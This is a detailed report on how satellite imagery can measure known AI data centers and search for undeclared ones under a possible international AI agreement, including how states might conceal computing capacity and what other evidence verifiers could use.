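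A launcher 20 metres long is about seven pixels long in Planet's three-metre images, enough to show that it has moved but not to identify it. The method is also slow, so it is of little use in a crisis, when a government needs an answer within days. It will also misjudge a real launcher that stays parked for months as a decoy.

Signing a satellite image lets others detect changes made after it leaves the supplier. A program computes a short number from the image, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters a single pixel. The supplier encrypts the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the supplier signed. This would help a government prove that an image is genuine when the accused state calls it a fake.

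Digitally signing an image costs almost nothing, but it gives limited protection. A supplier can edit an image before signing it and the signature will still be valid, so signing on board the satellite is safer than signing in an office. Most people see screenshots or compressed copies, which lose the signature. Until nearly all genuine images are signed, a missing signature does not show that an image is fake. A valid signature also does not show whether the object in the image is a decoy.

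People remain the best check on tricks designed to fool software, such as tyres and printed patterns. They are less reliable when the dummies are good and the camera is far away, as in Kosovo. Reviewing every image is also slow. Novices who checked candidate missile sites in China took 1.2 seconds per image tile. At that pace, one person would need about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to look at a million tiles.

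## Measuring known AI data centers

A large AI data center is much harder to disguise than a missile launcher, which a crew can hide in a shed or imitate with a wooden copy. The data center covers an area of many football pitches, usually takes more than a year to build, and needs rows of outdoor cooling equipment. Once someone has reported its location, a verifier next needs to estimate how much computing it can do.

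Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the growth of AI. Its database lists 99 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts (GW). IT power is the electrical power available to a site's computers, and cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the first version of the database, which covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. The estimated share was 44% in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and 46% on 3 December, according to its *Methodology*. The true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%, partly because the world total is itself estimated from chip sales.

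### What stands outside the building

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Modern AI halls produce so much heat that their cooling equipment, rectangular units with fans on top, usually stands around the building or on its roof, where a satellite can photograph it.

Backup generators and a substation also help distinguish a data center from a warehouse. The generators are plain boxes without fans, lined up beside the hall. The substation, which connects the site to the grid, is usually a grey yard full of transformers and cables in the United States. In China it is often inside a building, with only the cables showing, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also put substations indoors. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably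 a warehouse.

Generators also give a hint of a site's size, because operators often install enough to run the whole site. Where a local government publishes air-quality permits, these list the number of generators and the power of each. But the largest AI sites increasingly have much less generator capacity than the whole site would need, so Epoch AI relies mainly on cooling to estimate size.

People do most of the image analysis, as the table shows. AI tools help search permits and other documents, but the group describes no trained detector for the images.

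| Step | How Epoch AI does it |
|---|---|
| Locate the site | People follow up news reports, permits and company statements, then search images by eye |
| Identify the cooling equipment | People judge its type by eye |
| Count the units and fans and measure the fans | People work from images with pixels of 30 cm or less |
| Work out cooling capacity | A formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products |
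| Work out IT power | A formula with assumed overheads |
| Infer the number and type of chips | Formulas, company disclosures and estimates of who bought which chips |
| Decide when a building started running | People look for finished construction, moving fans and other signs |

The search for a data center's exact location can start with only the company and the county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the group looked through images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. It recognised the buildings there because they matched an Amazon data center it had already identified in Indiana.

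### Seven cooling towers in Omaha

The conversion from cooling to power uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power of the whole site divided by the power of its computers. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

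For example, an image of one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. For towers of this kind, the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 30 MW per tower.

A permit document provides a check. It gives the towers' capacity as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to heat as follows:

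1. The cooling industry counts three gallons a minute as one "cooling tower ton", so the flow amounts to 48,160 tons.
2. One such ton is 4,396 watts of heat.
3. 48,160 × 4,396 watts is about 212 MW.

The estimate from the image is within 1% of this figure, closer than one would expect from the measurement alone. Each fan is only about 18 pixels wide at 30 cm resolution, so if cooling capacity rises with fan area, measuring the fans one pixel too wide would add about 11% to the estimate.

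The permit confirms the cooling capacity but not the IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the ratio of cooling capacity to IT power should be between 1 and 1.2, so 210.5 MW of cooling would correspond to at least 175 MW of IT power. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists each building on the site at only 79 MW. Either Google has installed more than twice the cooling that its computers need or one of these figures is wrong. Some surplus would be normal, because operators install spare towers so that they can service one without shutting down. A company that expects to fit more powerful chips later may also build the cooling first. Surplus cooling can make an estimate of IT power much too high even when the tower count is correct.

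### How large the errors are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice the errors have been smaller. Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in two cases, and the model's estimates were nearly exact in both. Where it had some other reference, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value.

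These results make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the group adjusted it using the reference data after finding larger errors. More broadly, the group estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 300 MW, that means a range of about 215 to 420 MW.

The largest known error came from misidentifying cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the group applied its formula for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. Both look like rows of large fans from above, but a cooling tower evaporates water and so removes much more heat per fan. The group noticed the error because the estimate was so high, but it might have missed a similar one that made a 150 MW building look like 300 MW.

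The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious cooling fans outside to count. One of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

The best protection against misreading an image is a source that does not depend on it. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, the group collected six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Some estimates came from the cooling and chip models and others from direct reports of the site's power. A foreign verifier would have fewer documents, since many countries publish no permits.

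### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI expresses computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022. The conversion takes two more formulas:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

The last number is the H100's peak speed for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. The overheads come from the ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment that a server also contains, and they are large. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) allows 139 MW of IT power for 100,000 of them at a site in Memphis, Tennessee, or about 1.4 kilowatts (kW) each.

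Satellite images do not show which chips a data center contains. When the owner has not disclosed this, Epoch AI infers it from estimates of which chips each company bought, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For example, it might assume that a Google building that opened in early 2026 holds the chips Google was getting at the end of 2025. This is reasonable if a company installs chips as soon as they arrive, but it would fail if the company kept old chips in a new building or stockpiled new ones.

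When the owner discloses its chips, analysts can run the calculation in reverse as a test. Colossus 2, also in Memphis, belongs to SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), a SpaceX securities filing described a first group of about 110,000 Nvidia processors using about 210 MW. Epoch AI takes that to be the servers' power and multiplies it by 1.14, its standard allowance for other IT equipment, to get 239 MW. An image from September 2025 showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW.

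By June 2026 the site had grown about fourfold, and three methods gave similar estimates of its IT power. The processors in the filing implied 946 MW, the visible cooling about 850 MW, and the visible power supply about 900 MW. The database used the highest figure, which came from SpaceX. The images mainly showed that this figure was plausible.

### Why power is not computing capacity

Dividing a site's IT power by its computing capacity gives its power use per H100-equivalent. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for five sites.

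| Site | Chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger | Huawei Ascend | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.3 kW |
| SpaceX, Colossus 1 | Nvidia, mostly H100 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 1.2 kW |
| Google, Omaha | Google's own | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.2 kW |
| SpaceX, Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW |

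Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had 10% more power than Colossus 2 in these figures but about a quarter less computing capacity. In Epoch AI's latest list, Colossus 2 leads on both measures, with 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents.

The ratio can vary just as much within one site. Epoch AI lists every building at Omaha at 79 MW. The first, which opened in 2024, has an estimated 40,000 H100-equivalents, and the third, which opened in mid-2026, has 111,000. The fifth, which Google has not started building, should have about 400,000 in 2028. Two buildings with the same power could therefore differ tenfold in computing capacity, and Google could narrow the gap by replacing the chips in the older one, without any change visible to a satellite.

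These ratios come from Epoch AI's assumptions about which chips each company has, not from satellite measurements, so an error about the chips would change the computing estimate even if the power estimate were perfect. The H100-equivalent measures peak speed on one kind of arithmetic, and chips rarely run at their peak. Sites' power consumption typically averages 60 to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI.

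### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The method is most useful where owners disclose little. One of China's largest AI data centers is in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. It belongs to Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips and cannot buy Nvidia's best ones because of American export controls.

Huawei's Horinger campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) excluded the northern zone because its roofs had little cooling equipment. One building there had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbour had no visible cooling, while roofs in the southern zone were crowded with towers and chillers. AI servers can draw more than ten times as much power per rack as ordinary ones, so the northern buildings are unlikely to hold many. Counting buildings instead of cooling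 units would have badly overestimated the campus's AI capacity.

That left four buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists only 216 MW for them because it multiplies capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger area. This adjustment lowers the estimate by about a quarter, and it relies on a figure from a document that no image could confirm.

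Deciding which of the four were running required evidence that their cooling equipment was in use. A satellite records the colours of a scene at slightly different moments, so a fan leaves coloured fringes in the image only if it is turning. Water vapour above a cooling tower is another sign, although it is easiest to see in cold air.

| Building | What the images showed | Epoch AI's conclusion |
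|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fringes on some fans in June 2025, and vapour in March 2026 | Running since June 2025 |
| 4 | A crane and no vapour in March 2026, then fringes and parked cars in May | Running by May 2026 |
| 5 | Fringes on some fans in August 2026 | Running by August 2026 |
| 2 | Nearly complete in June 2026, with no sign of operation | Likely to start in December 2026 |

For Building 2, the group also relied on a local government notice that the builders had filed for completion in September, and allowed three months for the servers to be installed.

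The three running buildings have an estimated 170 MW of IT power and 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). Cottier and Bye checked the estimate against Huawei's sales. Horinger's main Huawei chip is the Ascend 910C, and the estimate implies that by August the site had received about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March. That share is plausible for a flagship site, but the estimate already used the same sales data, so the check is not independent.

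Colossus 2 had about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity when Cottier and Bye compared them. It had 5.6 times the power, and Nvidia's more efficient chips accounted for the remaining factor of 2.5. Even at 141,000 H100-equivalents, Horinger would have had about 13% of Colossus 2's capacity, so the uncertainty hardly affects the ranking. With the latest figure for Colossus 2, the central estimate of Horinger's capacity falls from 7% to about 5% of Colossus 2's.

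Even a large error would not change the result of a comparison this lopsided. It is much harder to tell whether Horinger is bigger than other Chinese sites. Cottier and Bye name two that probably match or slightly exceed it, VNET's at Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu.

### Checking what owners announce

Following a data center's construction is simpler than measuring the finished site, which takes sharp images and a model. In its 2026 study, the Federation of American Scientists compared images of the Ajman data center with announcements by its owner, Khazna Data Centers. Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each.

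Khazna's first announcement was accurate. The company said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and the Sentinel-2 image showing the new perimeter was from the day before. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and in late August the eastern end of the main building still had bare foundations.

The images do not support the obvious reading of "steel structures", though Khazna may have meant something narrower than the frame of the building. They also ruled out its original schedule, under which the site would have been running by the third quarter of 2025, because builders were still working on the roof in November 2025. By then Khazna had announced a new date for the first phase, December 2026. This is more realistic, since data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation.

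Satellite images taken before the roof goes on can also show the floor layout, which may indicate how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. The floor is visible for only a few months, so a verifier would have to order images during construction or rely on someone else having done so.

Optimistic announcements also occur outside the Gulf. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Musk announced that the site had reached 1 GW when Epoch AI's image showed cooling for only about 350 MW. Epoch AI's history of the site lists 490 MW of IT power in April 2026 and 946 MW in June, so Musk seems to have been describing planned capacity.

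### Turbines at Memphis

The older Memphis site, Colossus 1, is a better test of whether images can show that a company is breaking a rule. To start quickly, xAI generated some of its electricity on site with gas turbines. Local authorities offered permits for 15 turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones.

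Photographs from a specially commissioned plane flight exposed the extra turbines. Satellite images later helped check whether xAI was complying. An image from 19 October 2025 showed 12 turbines. Cleanview's *Colossus 1* still counts 12 in an image from May 2026 and estimates their combined output at about 198 MW.

This rule was unusually easy to check because it limited the number of turbines, which are large and stand outdoors, at one known address. But a limit on turbines at one address does not limit the power a company can use. For Colossus 2, xAI installed its turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, which Epoch AI suggests was possibly to get faster approval. An analyst who counted only the turbines next to the computers would have missed them.

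The grid connection at Colossus 1 was also visible. The local utility had labelled two substations on a Google Earth image, one of 8 MW and one planned at 150 MW. A third later appeared next to the second and was about the same size. The Federation of American Scientists inferred from the second substation's published capacity that the third would also supply about 150 MW. This estimate matched the utility's announcement of another 150 MW for the site.

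The cooling estimate for Colossus 1 was less steady. In September 2025, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's IT power from 340 to 268 MW because crews had removed some of the air-cooled chillers while installing cooling towers. It restored the higher figure in November, when the third substation was due to supply power. The method estimates how much IT power the outdoor equipment can support, and the images could not show whether any computers had stopped running between September and November.

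In May 2026 Anthropic, another AI company, agreed to use all of the site's computing capacity. It put that capacity at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips, close to the existing estimates of 340 MW and 230,000 chips. Images from February and mid-June show no major changes to the site, although Anthropic had probably begun running its AI models there between those dates.

### Heat from working computers

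Thermal images might show directly whether a site is operating. The Federation of American Scientists lists roofs, chillers and substations among the parts that could look warm, but leaves testing this to later research.

Amenaza Roboto, a Uruguayan news organisation, used 32,861 Landsat temperature readings to study the state telecommunications company's 12 MW data center in the city of Pando. The investigation, published by the Pulitzer Center, compared the years before construction (2000 to 2013) with the years of operation (2017 to 2025) and used two nearby warehouses as controls.

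The site became 2.1°C warmer relative to its surroundings. In the model, about 0.2°C of this came from general trends, most of the rest from roofs and asphalt replacing vegetation, and only 0.32°C from the servers and their cooling. The pattern of heat supports this explanation. The temperature fell steadily with distance from the warehouses but stayed almost level for the first 150 metres around the data center, as expected if fans were blowing hot air outwards.

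The study covers only one data center, so some other change at the site could account for part of the 0.32°C. The figure is an average over years of morning passes, so it shows that the site has been operating but not whether it was operating on a particular day. Landsat's thermal pixels are also too large to distinguish individual chillers.

A preprint by Marinoni and colleagues reported in March 2026 that data centers warm their surroundings by an average of 2°C. Critics objected that it had not separated the computers' heat from the warming caused by paving over vegetation, and that its pixels were a kilometre wide. At Pando, failing to separate the two sources of warming would have overstated the computers' effect about sixfold.

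The largest AI sites should be easier to detect than Pando because they give off far more heat. But cooling towers remove much of that heat by evaporating water, so it drifts away in the vapour instead of warming the ground or the roof. Colossus 1 now uses only cooling towers.

Sharper thermal images may overcome some of these problems. With HotSat-2's 3.5-metre pixels, an analyst could in principle see which individual chillers were warm. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that the satellite records mid-wave infrared and lacks the paired channels used to correct sea temperatures for moisture in the air. It is therefore better suited to comparing hot and cool spots in one image than to measuring exact temperatures.

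SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) makes much stronger claims. The company, which sells the images, says they reveal which substation units are under load and can show a data center starting up days or weeks before its owner announces it. Its example is a bitcoin-mining site in Texas, but the article does not compare the images with the site's power use. SatVu published the article two months before HotSat-2 launched. The article also describes monitoring that works regardless of weather, but clouds block thermal infrared.

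Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images and video from drones to determine when a site started running. Drones fly below the clouds and show much more detail, but a foreign verifier could not fly one over Horinger without China's permission.

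## Looking for undeclared data centers

Epoch AI could estimate the capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger because it already knew the site's location. If an agreement required states to declare their large AI data centers, a verifier would also need to find any that a state had left off its list. That is harder than measuring a known site, and researchers have done much less of it.

### How researchers find data centers now

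Epoch AI learns about most sites from company announcements, news reports, other organisations' databases and social media. It then uses satellite images, mainly to confirm the location and follow construction. When images of an area are not enough to locate a site, the group searches documents with AI tools and often finds an address in a permit.

Images have occasionally led the group to a site it did not know about. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. But it was already studying an area where a large data center was being built, which is very different from searching a whole country. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes the group's work, but few of the sites were hidden in the sense that matters for verification, because most could be traced through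 permits, news reports or company statements.

Other projects also start from a list. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) began with a vendor's records, matched the addresses to building outlines on OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-edited map, and then checked the buildings by hand in high-resolution images. Even with an address, the researchers could pick the wrong building on a campus or get an image older than the data center. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026) describes free software that downloads Sentinel-2 images of a project, but the user has to enter the coordinates first.

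The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even very large data centers without knowing roughly where they are, because the buildings may look too generic. It calls automated detection "primarily conceptual". A detector would need a large set of training images and a reliable way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings.

### What detectors have managed so far

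At least two tests give some idea of how well software can recognise data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports a test of a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat about 10 MW, which they estimate is 10,000 H100-equivalents, as the size below which satellite detection becomes unreliable. They acknowledge that this number comes from a single analysis. A classifier that finds all 20 sites in a small test could still have a true recall as low as 86%. Recall also does not measure how many ordinary buildings the classifier would flag by mistake.

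In *Infra-Bench CLS*, Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with free satellite images. They adapted seven general image models to recognise ten kinds of infrastructure, including airports, power plants and data centers, in tiles 600 metres wide. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 77.6% for data centers. Only airports and train stations had higher scores. This model, trained on 1.7 billion ordinary web pictures, beat models trained on satellite data.

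This is a good result for images with 10-metre pixels, but the test was much easier than a search. Guthrie and colleagues took the sites from OpenStreetMap and placed each one in the centre of its tile. Every tile contained one of ten kinds of infrastructure, including airports and sewage works but not warehouses. In a search, the model would mostly have to tell data centers from warehouses, factories and empty land.

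Covering China would take about 27 million tiles of this size. If the model wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 27,000 false alerts, and checking each with a $300 sharp image would cost about $8 million. A government could afford that. The bigger problem is that many of the flagged buildings would still be ambiguous in a sharp image.

### New construction is the best lead

Very large data centers are easiest to notice during construction. Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, measured the 42 largest American sites and found that they cover about 51 square kilometres, roughly 60% of which used to be cropland. The average site therefore covers about 12,000 Sentinel-2 pixels. A field of that size turning into a building site would be easy to find with change detection.

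The program would also flag housing estates, solar farms and warehouses. An analyst could rule out most of these by waiting, because a data center's cooling equipment and substation appear later in construction. Construction usually takes long enough for this, but xAI reportedly built Colossus 1 in 122 days. Where Sentinel-2 gets a clear view every fifteen days, that would give only about eight usable images.

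### Buildings that a search would miss

Cooling equipment is the best sign of a finished data center, but many other buildings have it too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American survey data in which 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. They suggest looking for buildings with more cooling equipment than is usual for their size. A 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers next to such a small building would be unusual. A state could avoid this mismatch by putting the same computers in a 20,000 square metre factory.

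Amazon's standard data center buildings have no visible fans to look for. Epoch AI recognised the ones in Mississippi by their resemblance to a site it already knew, but this method would not work for a design nobody had seen before.

Newer chips are harder to house this way. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a modern AI rack draws over 100 kW, compared with about 10 kW for an ordinary one, and needs liquid cooling. But a state that wanted to hide its computers could accept a less efficient layout and spread 6 MW of older chips, some of which run on air cooling, over 600 ordinary racks instead of 60 dense ones. The site would give off the same heat, but from a much larger building, where the cooling equipment would look less out of place.

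Putting a data center in an existing building skips land clearing, the most visible stage of construction. An analyst might still notice new chillers or a new substation, but only by comparing images of a building they had no particular reason to watch.

Underground data centers pose the same problem as Iran's tunnels. Satellite images would probably show the digging but not its purpose, and a state could pass it off as mining. The site would still need electricity and a way to get rid of its heat.

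Data centers might also be hidden underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 MW of power and 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed. Once in place, the pods would be invisible to optical and radar satellites. Thermal images would rarely reveal them, because even a slow current of 0.17 metres per second would keep surface warming within normal temperature variation. In calm water, though, the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, which thermal satellites might detect.

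Construction would be much easier to see. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that such a site needs. Most broadcast their positions, and radar images can find those that stop broadcasting.

Maintenance is another obstacle to hiding a data center underwater. When Meta trained one of its models on 16,384 H100s, failures interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days. If interruptions increased in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted every half hour. Many repairs require someone to replug or clean a part by hand. The underwater study concludes that a state would find it easier to hide a data center underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

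### Twenty buildings instead of one

A state could also split one large data center into many small ones. Most sites in Epoch AI's database use 1.2 to 2.1 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, so 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 120 to 210 MW. The table shows the effect of spreading them out. The last column assumes chillers like those at Colossus 2, where 121 units could cool about 200 MW.

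| Buildings | H100-equivalents in each | IT power of each | Air-cooled chillers at each, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 120–210 MW | 70–130 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 24–42 MW | 15–25 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 6–10 MW | 4–6 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.2–2.1 MW | 1 or 2 |

With 20 buildings, each site would draw roughly 7 to 16 MW from the grid, including cooling and other overheads, about as much as many factories. Most would be near or below the size at which Clymer's classifier started missing data centers. With 100 buildings, each would need no more cooling than a hospital or a large hotel.

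Such a split is only useful if the separate sites can train one model together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be feasible for a determined state. Google had already trained its Gemini models across several data centers, and researchers have found ways for sites to exchange data less often. Their example is 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each. They argue that a government that wanted to break an agreement could easily pay if splitting the work made it 30% more expensive, a figure they assume rather than measure. That increase would mean 26 sites instead of 20, which would hardly make the search easier.

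Each site also gets smaller over time. With the newer Nvidia chips at Colossus 2, which use 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent, each of the 20 buildings would need about 4 MW. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that computing per watt grows about 1.6 times each year, and that the computing needed to train a model of the same ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If both trends continued for two years, training that takes a 120 MW site today would take about 5 MW, so a state could fit it into one of the 20 buildings.

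Some proposed rules would apply to much smaller clusters. One agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten review would require monitoring any group of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s use about as much electricity as 20 American homes, and satellite imagery can't help find clusters that small.

### The argument over whether anyone could hide one

Epoch AI argues that gigawatt-scale data centers are hard to keep secret because their cooling equipment is too large to miss and thousands of people from many companies work on their construction. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. The group therefore thinks it is misleading to compare AI development to the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs.

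This is convincing for gigawatt sites, but it does not show that a verifier could find all of a state's computing capacity. Epoch AI also expected that companies would not need to spread their training over several sites for about two years, because single data centers were growing fast enough. But that forecast is about what companies need, and a state trying to avoid detection would have a reason to split its training even if it cost more. Epoch AI warns that obscure sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

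Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, were more sceptical in late 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they argued that it is difficult to determine a data center's power use, or the number and type of its chips, from satellite images. They were right about the chips, which are not visible from above, but Epoch AI's estimates show that they were too pessimistic about power, at least for large sites. A verifier would have to find a building and separately determine what it contains.

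Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared images "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers, because computers give off heat that is difficult to mask. But journalists who knew the address of the 12 MW data center in Uruguay and averaged years of readings could barely detect the servers' heat. Most of the 20 buildings in the example would be smaller than that.

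HotSat-2 could pick out individual chillers, but many ordinary buildings also have warm chillers on their roofs. So infrared images seem more useful for checking a suspicious building than for finding one.

Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips instead of searching for data centers. They give three reasons:

- A state could probably hide each cluster of 5,000 chips. One would use about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes.
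- Chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. In 2024, over 80% of data center electricity went to other kinds of computing, so inspectors would spend much of their time at irrelevant sites, some of them running secret government networks.
- Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, so it is easier to follow them from the start.

They still recommend monitoring data center construction as well, and they think it might be enough where nobody is trying hard to cheat.

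Chip tracking works best for chips that manufacturers have not yet sold. Records of chips already in use have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and the rest belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify many of these owners and leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

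A million chips could supply about ten clusters of 100,000. Knowing who owns the chips also does not reveal where they are. Epoch AI's list probably covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, and most of the rest is likely to be at ordinary sites that nobody has catalogued. A verifier therefore cannot tell a secret data center from one that is merely missing from the list. Mandatory declarations would help a great deal.

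Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that most data centers with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents are detectable if nobody is hiding them. They do not think a verifier could rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively hiding them, though they expect larger sites to be difficult to conceal.

### Fake chillers and redirected heat

A state could make a search harder by putting fake chillers on ordinary warehouses. Suppose it has 20 hidden sites and puts fakes on 400 other buildings, and a detector flags 90% of both. The verifier gets 378 alerts, of which 18 are real. If the agreement allowed 20 inspections a year and the verifier chose among the alerts at random, it would find about one hidden site a year.

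A fake chiller would be cheap because it is only a box with fans on top. An analyst could check whether the fans turn by looking for coloured fringes in sharp images, but the state could run the fans. The heat is more expensive to fake. Six chillers at full capacity give off about 10 MW, so heating the dummies on all 400 buildings would take about 4 GW. Sharp thermal images would therefore help analysts remove decoys from the list, as long as the real chillers were running hard when the satellite passed.

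A state could also use fake cooling at a declared site. It could declare 100,000 chips, build enough cooling for all of them and move half of the chips elsewhere. The images would match the declaration, and only someone who counted the chips inside would notice.

Hiding a data center's heat is often easier than faking heat. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could pump the heat into a large body of water. All the heat from a 200 MW data center would warm a river flowing at 500 cubic metres per second by only about 0.1°C. It would warm a small river flowing at 20 cubic metres per second by about 2.4°C, which might reveal the site.

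Wasil and colleagues also point out that a state could put a data center inside a power plant, where it would not need electricity from the public grid. Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 km from a 5,900 MW nuclear plant in South Korea. A 200 MW data center at a plant that size would add less than 2% to its waste heat, so thermal images would probably show nothing unusual.

### Evidence that does not come from satellites

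A state can change what its data centers look like by splitting and disguising them, but it still has to get the chips, pay for them and employ people who know about the sites. The table shows the evasion methods that Wasil and colleagues list and how splitting would affect each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | After a split into 20 sites | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity records | Much weaker, because each site resembles a factory | Generate power on site or build inside a power plant |
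| Customs records | Unchanged, because the total number of imported chips is the same | Make chips at home or use older ones |
| Chip makers' sales records | Unchanged | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Possibly stronger, because more sites need staff | Keep teams small and watch them closely |

Electricity records are the closest substitute for satellite images, because many data centers draw nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. However, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an average capacity of about 75 MW. A verifier would need the electricity company's cooperation, or spies, to get the records.

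Generating power on site avoids the grid but adds equipment to look for, such as the gas turbines that exposed xAI in Memphis. Scher and Thiergart mention naval reactors as an alternative. The United States has at least 100, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

Customs records would be most useful against a country that imports its chips. A sudden rise in chip imports, far beyond what the declared data centers could use, would be a strong sign that the country's declaration was incomplete. The records would be much less useful against China, where Huawei makes its own AI chips. A verifier would need to inspect the chip factories there, which would require China's agreement.

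*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds the records of companies that supply data centers with other specialised equipment. It also notes that whistleblowers and a documented chain of custody for chips could still work if a state spread its training over many small sites.

These sources could also make satellite images more useful, because searching one town is much easier than searching a whole country. If customs records showed that 5,000 chips had gone to a company there, an analyst could go through older images of the town's industrial buildings and look for one that gained a substation and a few chillers around the time of delivery. The images would not prove that the chips were inside, but inspectors could use them to decide which building to ask to visit.

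## What imagery could check in an AI agreement

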